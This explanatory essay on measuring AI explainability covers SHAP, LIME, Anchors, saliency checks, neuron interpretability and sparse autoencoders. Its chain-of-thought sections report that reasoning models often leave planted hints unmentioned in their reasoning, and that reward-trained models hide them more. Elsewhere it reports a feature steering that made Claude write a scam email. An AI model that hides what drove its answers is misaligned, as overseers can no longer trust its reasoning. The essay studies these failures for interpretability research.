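*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

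Suppose a model uses only income and debts, and higher scores are better. To find the score "with income only", the software fixes the applicant's income and averages the model's output over other people's debts. The results are:

| What the model gets | Score |
|---|---|
| No information about her | 40 |
| Her income only | 60 |
| Her debts only | 30 |
| Her income and her debts | 70 |

The effect of adding an input depends on what the model already has, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

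| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debts | 60 − 40 = 20 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Debts first, then income | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 30 | 0 |

The two averages add up to 30, which is exactly the gap between her score of 70 and the starting point of 40. With n inputs, the formula for input i is

SHAP score of i = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [score(S and i) − score(S)]

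Here S runs through every set of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has all three of these desirable properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger effect. But the exact calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. For example, the 23 inputs in the FICO loan data form about 8.4 million sets.

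In the example, the applicant's debts get a score of zero, even though adding them to her income raises her score from 60 to 70, which would get her the loan if the pass mark is 65. (Perhaps debts look bad by themselves but, together with a high income, suggest that she can manage credit.) The zero is correctly calculated as the average of a harmful effect and a helpful one, but most people would take it to mean that her debts didn't matter. The applicant would need to know about both effects.

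### Why availability gives almost 100%

Lundberg and Lee note that one version of their method, Kernel SHAP, works on any model, which is why all ten of the invented company's systems, even the chatbot, met the availability standard. Somebody could leave words out of a customer's message and record how the probability of the chatbot's reply changes. The few exceptions would mostly be systems that nobody can query often enough, for example because a supplier limits access.

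The share of systems whose outputs can be given explanations mainly measures how many systems accept repeated queries. Replacing every weight in the image classifiers with a random number would not change it.

Some researchers use narrower measures of coverage. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes input coverage as the fraction of inputs for which a method gives a valid result. What counts as valid depends on the method. For LIME, it can mean that enough altered versions of the input fall on each side of the decision to fit a reliable formula. For a set of rules, it means that at least one rule applies to the input. For explanations that cite similar past cases, it can mean that a similar enough case exists.

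DFKI's *Output Coverage* describes a companion measure, the fraction of the model's possible outputs that appear in the explanation. Suppose a lending model can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a loan officer, and the bank summarises the model in a set of rules. If the rules apply to 640 of 1,000 test applications, input coverage is 64%. If they include approvals and refusals but no referrals, output coverage is two thirds. Rules with both scores could still produce different decisions from the model, so coverage should be reported with a measure of accuracy.

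### Anchors

Two years after LIME, its inventors criticised it for leaving people unsure where an explanation applies. LIME might show that the word "not" made a film review look positive, because the review said "not bad". A reader could easily apply that lesson to a review that says "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed if-then rules instead. Each rule, or anchor, has two scores:

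- Precision: among inputs that satisfy the rule, the share for which the model gives the same output as in the case under explanation.
- Coverage: the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everything, and adds one condition at a time until precision is high enough. Ribeiro and colleagues required 95%. They tried this on a model of 400 boosted trees, much like the invented company's, that predicts whether a loan will turn out badly. One anchor was that a credit score of 649 or less leads to a prediction of "bad loan". Another required both a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000. Ribeiro and colleagues say that such rules explain the model on only part of its input space.

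That part can be fairly small. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) shows an anchor with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22 for a model that predicts deaths from health records. A doctor who knew this rule could reliably predict the model's output for only 22% of patients. Three rules with that coverage might explain 22% to 66% of cases, depending on how much they overlap.

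A bank could instead generate a new anchor for each applicant. Nearly every applicant might then have one, even if each anchor applied to hardly anybody else. But the Alan Turing Institute warns that a search for an anchor may find none that is suitable if the required precision is too strict or the model is very complex.

Complexity seems to matter in practice. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that anchors had relatively high coverage on single decision trees and random forests, but not on LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. A rival method covered more of the inputs to LightGBM, but its precision was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, below what anchors usually achieved. A company could therefore raise its coverage by accepting less accurate rules, and readers couldn't tell this from the coverage figure alone.

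### When two methods disagree

Anchors come with a measure of accuracy, but feature attributions usually don't. One indirect check is whether different methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another.

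Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. Two of their measures were feature agreement and rank agreement. Suppose LIME ranks our applicant's debts first, her income second and her missed payments third, while SHAP ranks income first, debts second and length of credit history third. The lists share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 0.67. No input has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.

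For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Agreement tended to be lower for complex models and for data with many inputs. But LIME and SHAP had a rank agreement of 0.85 on photographs when both used the same patches of the image.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME describes how the score responds to small changes in one applicant's details, whereas SHAP compares her with everybody else, and both could be right. The disagreement becomes a problem when a lender has to write down two principal reasons. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses to a survey described either an arbitrary way of choosing between explanations or no way at all, though the survey included only 14 people.

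The study is several years old, and its models were small. Later work has tried to remove the disagreement during training, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much there is. That would spare a lender from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Sanity checks

An older and simpler test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and made a new map after each step. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise randomly shuffled image labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the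 correct labels.

A map that describes what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests. Two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when the network's weights were random. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without using the model. If the invented company used Guided Backpropagation or Guided GradCAM on its image classifiers, it would have an explanation for every picture but know almost nothing about the classifiers.

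Passing a sanity check shows only that the map responds to the model, which a wrong explanation can do too. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) recounts that other researchers redesigned the test using images that combine several objects or parts of objects, and Guided Backpropagation passed the new version. I would still be wary of a method that gives the same picture for a trained network and a random one, but "passed a sanity check" means little unless the company says which check.

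### What attributions can't establish

The misleading zero in the SHAP example is one case of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every attribution method with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and if a model just adds up separate effects, each input's score must depend only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both have these properties.

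Suppose our applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise her score or lower it, and she can see only the attributions. Her guesses have two success rates: how often she says "raise" when that is right, and how often she says "lower" when that is right. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each. Always saying "raise" gives 100% and 0%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for moderately complex models such as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee more than this:

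success rate for "raise" + success rate for "lower" ≤ 100%

The reason is that SHAP compares her with other people, some of whom have very different incomes. Changing the model's outputs for those people can give her income any attribution, even if the outputs for people similar to her stay the same. SHAP can therefore give her identical attributions for two models that respond in opposite ways to a pay rise.

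This is a worst case, and a lender doesn't choose its model to make SHAP fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. For a purely linear model, all these methods give the right answer.

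FinRegLab's more encouraging results for credit models don't contradict this, because a tool could pass FinRegLab's test without showing which direction of change would help the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A bank would produce the earlier statement about £45,000 this way, and no theorem about attributions rules this out. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs that have to change together. With ten watermark pixels and a model whose output never changes too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the cases in which the watermark matters, without false alarms.

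A later paper, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. In the SHAP example, income and debts as a group would get all 30 points. That is correct, but the applicant still wouldn't know which of the two to change.

### The test has settings too

Many tests of faithfulness remove the inputs that an explanation calls important and measure how far the model's output falls. But an image model needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with a baseline, such as black, the average colour or random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) evaluated more than 20,000 explanations with 11 baselines and found that the ranking of attribution methods changed considerably with the baseline.

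This happens even with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Take the score 3a + b, for an input with a = 1 and b = 6. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 6, so b looks more important. But adding a small amount of noise to a changes the score three times as much as adding the same amount to b, so now a looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, one family of attribution methods is optimal with a baseline of zero and a different family is optimal with noise.

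A related test starts from an empty image and adds the important pixels back. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the score came from images unlike any in the network's training data, so it may measure how the network responds to unfamiliar images. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline tailored to each network, an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This gave a better compromise than existing baselines, although Picard and colleagues don't consider the problem solved.

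The invented company's 70% would therefore depend on the baseline as well as the pass mark, and a company that tried all 11 baselines could publish the most flattering result. It would be better to choose one baseline before seeing the scores and report it with the figure.

### The model's own account

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, which seems to offer an easier way to get an explanation. Researchers can test whether this explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

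*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a larger test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text, models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, in about a third of attempts.

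Young measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the cases without any. Some of the results were:

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
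| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh on one measure and first on the other. For hints about a professor's opinion, the overall rate is 53.9% on the first measure and 97.3% on the second. Presumably the reasoning often mentions the professor without stating that his opinion determined the answer, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts.

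DeepSeek-R1's rate is also nearly twice what Anthropic found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. The two studies therefore don't establish that reasoning models have become more honest. The newer DeepSeek model did do better than the older one in the same test, but model size made little difference, and developers have since released stronger models.

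Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. By Claude's judgement, they acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. These rates also cover only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so we can't use them to work out what share of ordinary answers come with a faithful account.

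People who use a deployed system may see even less. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the rates were 93% and 0%. A customer who can read only that model's final answers would not learn about the hint, so an explained share based on the reasoning text would be far too high for her.

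### Putting internal activity into words

If a model's own account can't be trusted, another possibility is to translate its internal activity directly. Some tools feed the activity of one language model, the target, into a second model, the verbaliser, which answers questions about that activity in plain English. Researchers hope this will reveal something about the target that nobody could learn from the text it was reading.

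In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such tools on facts like a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave the same kind of model the original text without the internal activity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool and the control each answered 64% of questions correctly. With a Mistral model, the tool scored 61% and the control 68%. Access to the internal activity gave no detectable advantage in these tests.

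Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activity. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the better tool on most of the tasks. This shows that verbalisers could score well by reconstructing the input, though it doesn't prove that they do. When Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser knowledge that the target lacked, it often answered from that knowledge and attributed it to the target.

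Suppose a bank uses a verbaliser on a language model that has just refused our applicant, and gets a report that the model was worried about her debts. Her debts are in the application, so the verbaliser might have produced the same report just from reading it. The bank could check by running the verbaliser on the application alone. If the report is the same, the bank has no evidence that it describes the model.

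These experiments used fairly small models and simple facts, and a better tool might pass the same controls. Until one does, fluent descriptions of a model's activity are poor evidence that the model has been explained.

### Are partly faithful explanations useful?

Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed that LIME was completely faithful. They argue that complete faithfulness is often impossible unless the explanation is the whole model, and that an explanation has to be right only near the case in question. They also showed that such an approximate explanation can be enough to expose a serious fault that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. One of their classifiers sorted online discussion group messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the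 message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

Young describes a similar defence of chain of thought, that it can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation. Suppose, for illustration, that improper hints determine 50 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the model mentions the hint in 70% of those cases and in no others. Somebody who reads all the reasoning will catch 35 of the 50. Of the 965 answers that mention no hint, 15 still depend on one, which is about 1.6%, compared with 5% of all answers. If the model mentioned only 25% of the hints that determined its answers, the 1.6% would rise to 3.8%.

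That benefit is worth keeping even though the reasoning is incomplete. But the mention rate may be lowest where it matters most. According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. At that rate, reading the reasoning would hardly reduce the risk.

Partly faithful explanations are therefore much better for finding faults than for showing there are none. A developer who follows a false lead from LIME loses an afternoon, but a rejected applicant who gets a false reason may spend a year paying off debts that had nothing to do with the decision. The bank could check the reason before sending her the letter by rerunning the model with lower debts.

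## How many of a language model's neurons can be understood?

Rerunning a model can test the reason for one decision, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network. To study that, researchers often start with the neurons, and the share they can explain depends heavily on the test. In 2023, researchers could explain 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In October 2026, one of those researchers estimated that about 70% of the same neurons have one main meaning.

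### How OpenAI scored its explanations

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to examine one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the method, which has three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activity at each word, and writes a short explanation such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
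2. Simulate: using only that explanation, GPT-4 guesses how active the neuron will be at each word of a text.
3. Compare: software scores how well the guesses match the neuron's real activity.

Here is an invented example for the film neuron:

| | She | watched | the | film | twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Guess from the explanation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

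The score is essentially a correlation, which is 1 when the guesses rise and fall exactly with the real activity and about 0 when they are useless. Here it is 0.95. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in the neuron's activity that the explanation accounts for, in this case 91%.

The 1.7% comes from a much lower pass mark. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance (a correlation of about 0.71 or higher) for 5,203 neurons. OpenAI's summary of the study, which shares the study's title, reports that more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. A slightly stricter pass mark therefore removes most of the explained neurons. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that even the 1.7%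 came from the team's most generous measure.

The method was too strict in one respect, because a neuron failed whenever GPT-4 explained it badly. OpenAI found that human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and that scores rose when a stronger model wrote the explanation or when GPT-4 revised its explanation after generating counterexamples. Some of the other 98.3% of neurons presumably had a simple meaning that GPT-4's explanation didn't capture.

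In another respect, the test was too lenient. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the same explanations through two harder tests. The first checks whether a neuron responds to all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and to no others. The second intervenes on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to handle that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the first test, and the second found that the neurons had little or no causal effect. A researcher who required explanations to pass both tests might well have reported a share close to zero.

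### Cats, cars and superposition

The 1.7% figure fitted most researchers' existing belief that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a textbook case of polysemanticity.

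The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a layman's guide to the idea, describes two neurons that represent five concepts between them. "Dog" might be an activity of 0.5 in neuron A and 0 in neuron B, and "apple" might be 1 in A and 0.5 in B. Neuron A is then active for both dogs and apples, which makes it hard to understand when studied alone.

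Packing concepts together can cause mistakes. If "heart" is 0.5 in both neurons, a text about a dog and a heart produces 1 in A and 0.5 in B, which is the code for "apple". Such mistakes do little harm if dogs and hearts seldom appear together. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a large network could in theory represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with only occasional confusion.

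If superposition is the main cause of polysemanticity, explaining neurons one at a time is the wrong approach, and researchers should first separate the combinations. Many have tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. But a neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y, using the identity

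x × y = (x + y)² ÷ 4 − (x − y)² ÷ 4

Some of a language model's neurons represent a single quantity, the sum x + y. A researcher who varied x and y separately, without thinking of their sum, would find that such a neuron responds to both and might conclude that it mixes two concepts.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that neurons can also start responding to unrelated things by accident during training, even when the network has plenty of neurons for everything it needs to represent. Each of these explanations can be true of different neurons. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed superposition as a cause of polysemanticity.

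### Cammarata changes his mind

Nick Cammarata had the original idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons. He now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, which published his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In it, he argues that he and most of the field misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics reports that round shapes inhibit it, and that Cammarata spotted the pattern in about five seconds after thousands of hours studying the model.

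He thinks most such neurons come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then adds others that develop from it. In his example from a language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each meaning developed from the last, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think they were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, the network puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time.

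Other neurons look confusing because the observer lacks some knowledge. One neuron in a large language model responded to "pr", to strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they also contained "pr" words. A person who couldn't decode them would reasonably have called the neuron polysemantic.

This kind of reinterpretation is risky because a clever enough observer can find something in common among almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary on the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. These seem unrelated until someone suggests that they all come from Italy. That explanation could be right, but there are so many countries and categories to try that one of them was likely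 to fit.

A good explanation should therefore predict something new. "V shapes" does this fairly well, because it excludes round objects as well as covering the pointed ones. "Products of Italy" would need a similar test, such as whether the neuron responds to Italian cheese but not to German cars. As a control, researchers could also give the explainer lists that each mix items from ten different neurons, presented as if one neuron had responded to all of them. If the explainer finds a single convincing meaning for half of these lists, its success with real neurons is much less impressive.

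Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the revision clarifies that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is sensible, but the older description may still apply. If later layers use the neuron's activity as evidence of a cat in one picture and of a car in another, "detects V shapes" correctly describes what activates the neuron but omits how the network uses it.

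### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

Cammarata examined 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL using modern AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, with details to follow in a technical companion paper. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he calls the language-model audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

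It is tempting to say that the explained share of neurons has risen from 1.7% to 90% in three years, but this isn't a like-for-like comparison:

| | 2023 | 2026, older model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audit |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Modern AI tools | Modern AI tools |
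| Judge | Automatic score | Cammarata, with AI tools | Cammarata's team, with AI tools |
| Criterion | Explanation captures over half of the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that passes | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Sampling error is the smallest of the problems. With 500 neurons chosen at random, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is too small to explain a rise from 1.7% to 70%.

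The share of neurons that can be understood depends on whether an audit counts whole neurons or their poles, meaning their positive and negative sides. A neuron that responds to legal language on its positive side and to recipes on its negative side has one meaning at each pole, so both poles pass, but the neuron as a whole might fail because the two meanings are unrelated. If an audit covered both poles of every neuron it looked at and 90% of the poles passed, between 80% and 90% of the neurons would have two passing poles, depending on how often the failures occur in the same neurons. The share could be far lower if a neuron had to have one meaning across both poles.

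Qwen3-32B's neurons may also be easier to understand. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. But OpenAI's 2023 method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers were harder to explain. Both could be correct if large models have specific but unfamiliar concepts that GPT-4 couldn't identify. Cammarata describes a neuron for feeling vindicated when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, a clear concept that would be easy to miss in a list of examples.

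### Better tools or an easier test?

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the most informative comparison, because the model and the unit are the same. Almost all of the difference must come from better explanations, an easier test, or both. Separating these would take four measurements, and the reported figures provide two:

| | 2023 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 explanations | 1.7% | ? |
| 2026 explanations | ? | About 70% |

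Even with all four, the split might depend on which change is made first. Suppose the new explanations scored 25% on the old test and the old explanations scored 30% on the new one. The tools would account for 23 percentage points of the increase if the explanations were changed first, but 40 if the test were changed first. The effects of the applicant's income and debts in the SHAP example depended on order in the same way.

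There is good evidence that the share of neurons we can explain depends on the tools we use to explain them. In 2023, human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and more capable models wrote better explanations than weaker ones. The models of 2026 can therefore probably explain many of the neurons that GPT-4 explained badly.

There is also good evidence that the test became easier. In the essay, Cammarata accepts two things that the 2023 score penalised. He proposes counting a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, on the grounds that the network treats them as similar. His description of a typical neuron also allows for some use of low-level activity outside the main concept.

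A hypothetical neuron shows how much this could matter. Over 1,000 words of text, its activity is 10 on the ten words about sailing, 3 on 200 other words of all kinds, and 0 on the rest. Its ten strongest responses are all about sailing, so most people would say it has one main meaning. But "responds to sailing" accounts for only 38% of the variance, because there are so many weak responses. This neuron would pass the 2026 test but fail the 2023 one, even with a perfect description of its main meaning.

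Neither cause therefore seems likely to account for the whole rise, but the evidence doesn't show which contributed more. The missing measurement would be quite easy to make. Cammarata has explanations for a sample of 500 neurons, and another model could use them to predict the neurons' activity on new text, as GPT-4 did in 2023. If 40% of the explanations captured more than half of the variance, that would be a large improvement on 1.7% by the original standard, but if only 5% did, most of the rise would have come from the definition of a main meaning.

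Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that definition is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata argues in the essay that polysemanticity often reflects the observer's understanding more than the neuron itself, since it may only mean that nobody has found a good explanation yet. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question", and he has come to think of a neuron as a gate that lets some information through and blocks the rest.

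He may be right, but then the 90% figure also measures almost the wrong thing. If what matters is what a neuron lets through, the audit should measure how well people can predict the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

Part of this disagreement is about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, finds that researchers use at least five criteria for a neuron or other unit with a single meaning:

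- It responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

The same neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron's inputs are coherent to anyone who knows how it developed. But if it still responds to "iy" in other words, it isn't a reliable detector of home improvement, and someone could reasonably split it into three parts. Cammarata would count it as clean and Nanda might not, even if they agreed on every fact about its activity.

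### Why a dictionary of neurons isn't an explanation

Nanda's other objection would still apply even if everyone agreed on the 90%. Safety researchers want to know that a model won't do something terrible, and an account of what each neuron mostly does can't guarantee that. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and nobody would suspect this from either label.

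The religion experiment described earlier suggests a more ordinary case. Suppose a language model assesses our loan applicant, and researchers know the main meaning of every neuron. One neuron responds to high debts and another to a mention of her religion. Each adds 2 to the model's score for "refuse", and the model refuses anyone whose score is above 3. Neither is enough for a refusal alone, but the two together are. No neuron stands for the combination, so even a complete and correct dictionary of neurons would have no entry for it. The researchers would also have to look at how strongly each neuron affects the output.

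Two neurons are easy to study together, but GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and many behaviours probably depend on larger groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together. It found groups of up to 128 neurons that passed its tests of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3% of new prompts.

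Weak activity adds to the problem. Imagine that one strongly active neuron with a clear label adds 4 to the score for "refuse", while 1,000 barely active neurons each subtract 0.01. The strong neuron seems to explain the score, but the others together subtract 10, which brings the total to −6. An audit based on each neuron's main meaning would miss this, because those meanings don't describe what the 1,000 neurons are doing here.

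People may understand most of a model's neurons but few of its behaviours. If a behaviour depends on 20 poles and people have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they have only about a 12% chance of understanding all 20. With the 70% figure for GPT-2 XL's neurons, the chance is less than 0.1%.

Cammarata would call that calculation too pessimistic. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved piece constrains the pieces around it. If researchers understand 19 of the 20 poles and know how all of them connect, they may be able to infer what the last one does. He even suggests that understanding an entire network could be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. "Deception", for instance, may consist of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would find by looking for deception directly.

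This is a reasonable hope, and a nearly complete dictionary would be a much better starting point than one with 1.7% of the entries. But the argument relies on the connections between neurons, and the 90% doesn't measure how well anyone understands those. The dictionary may also need frequent updating. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour can settle during training while the neurons responsible for it keep changing, so a company that trains its model further could make some entries wrong without changing the model's behaviour.

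To give our applicant a faithful reason for refusing her loan, a bank that uses Qwen3-32B to assess loans would need to know which neurons affected her result, how they combined, and how much of the result they leave unexplained. The bank can't learn this from the fact that 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main function.

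## How much of a model's computation do the identified parts account for?

Researchers can measure how much a set of parts contributes by removing those parts, or by running the model with only those parts, and comparing the results with the model's normal behaviour. On one simple grammar task, about 200 neurons account for almost all of a model's performance. A method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traces how a model arrives at a particular answer. In 2025, it gave the company's own researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neither figure measures how much of a model's total computation has been explained, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

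### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Many of these measurements start with a sparse autoencoder, the second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activity at one place, such as the middle layer. For each token (a word or word fragment), this gives a list of thousands of numbers.
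2. An encoder turns that list into a much longer one, which contains a strength for every feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero.
3. A decoder stores a fixed pattern for each feature. It multiplies each pattern by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get an approximate copy of the original activity.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the copy accurate while keeping the strengths low.
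5. Researchers, or another language model, read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a label.

In the standard version, training minimises

loss = average of [squared error of the copy + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)]

where λ determines how heavily the strengths count.

In a very small example, the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features. "Loan" has the pattern (1, 0), "lateness" has (0, 1), and "late loan payment" has (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could copy the activity as 3 × "loan" plus 4 × "lateness", with a total strength of 7, or as 5 × "late loan payment", with a total strength of 5. Both copies are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower total strength, which uses the single, more specific feature.

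That shortens the description, but the "loan" feature then stays off while the model is reading about a loan. Barez and colleagues warn that this problem, known as absorption, makes a feature an unreliable detector of its own concept. Someone using the "loan" feature to find every text about loans would miss this one.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method works on a large commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Some features clearly affected what the model did. For example, the model normally refused to write scam emails, but it wrote one when the researchers turned up a feature for them. The autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65%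 of the variance in the layer's activity, so up to 35% was missing.

### Three formulas

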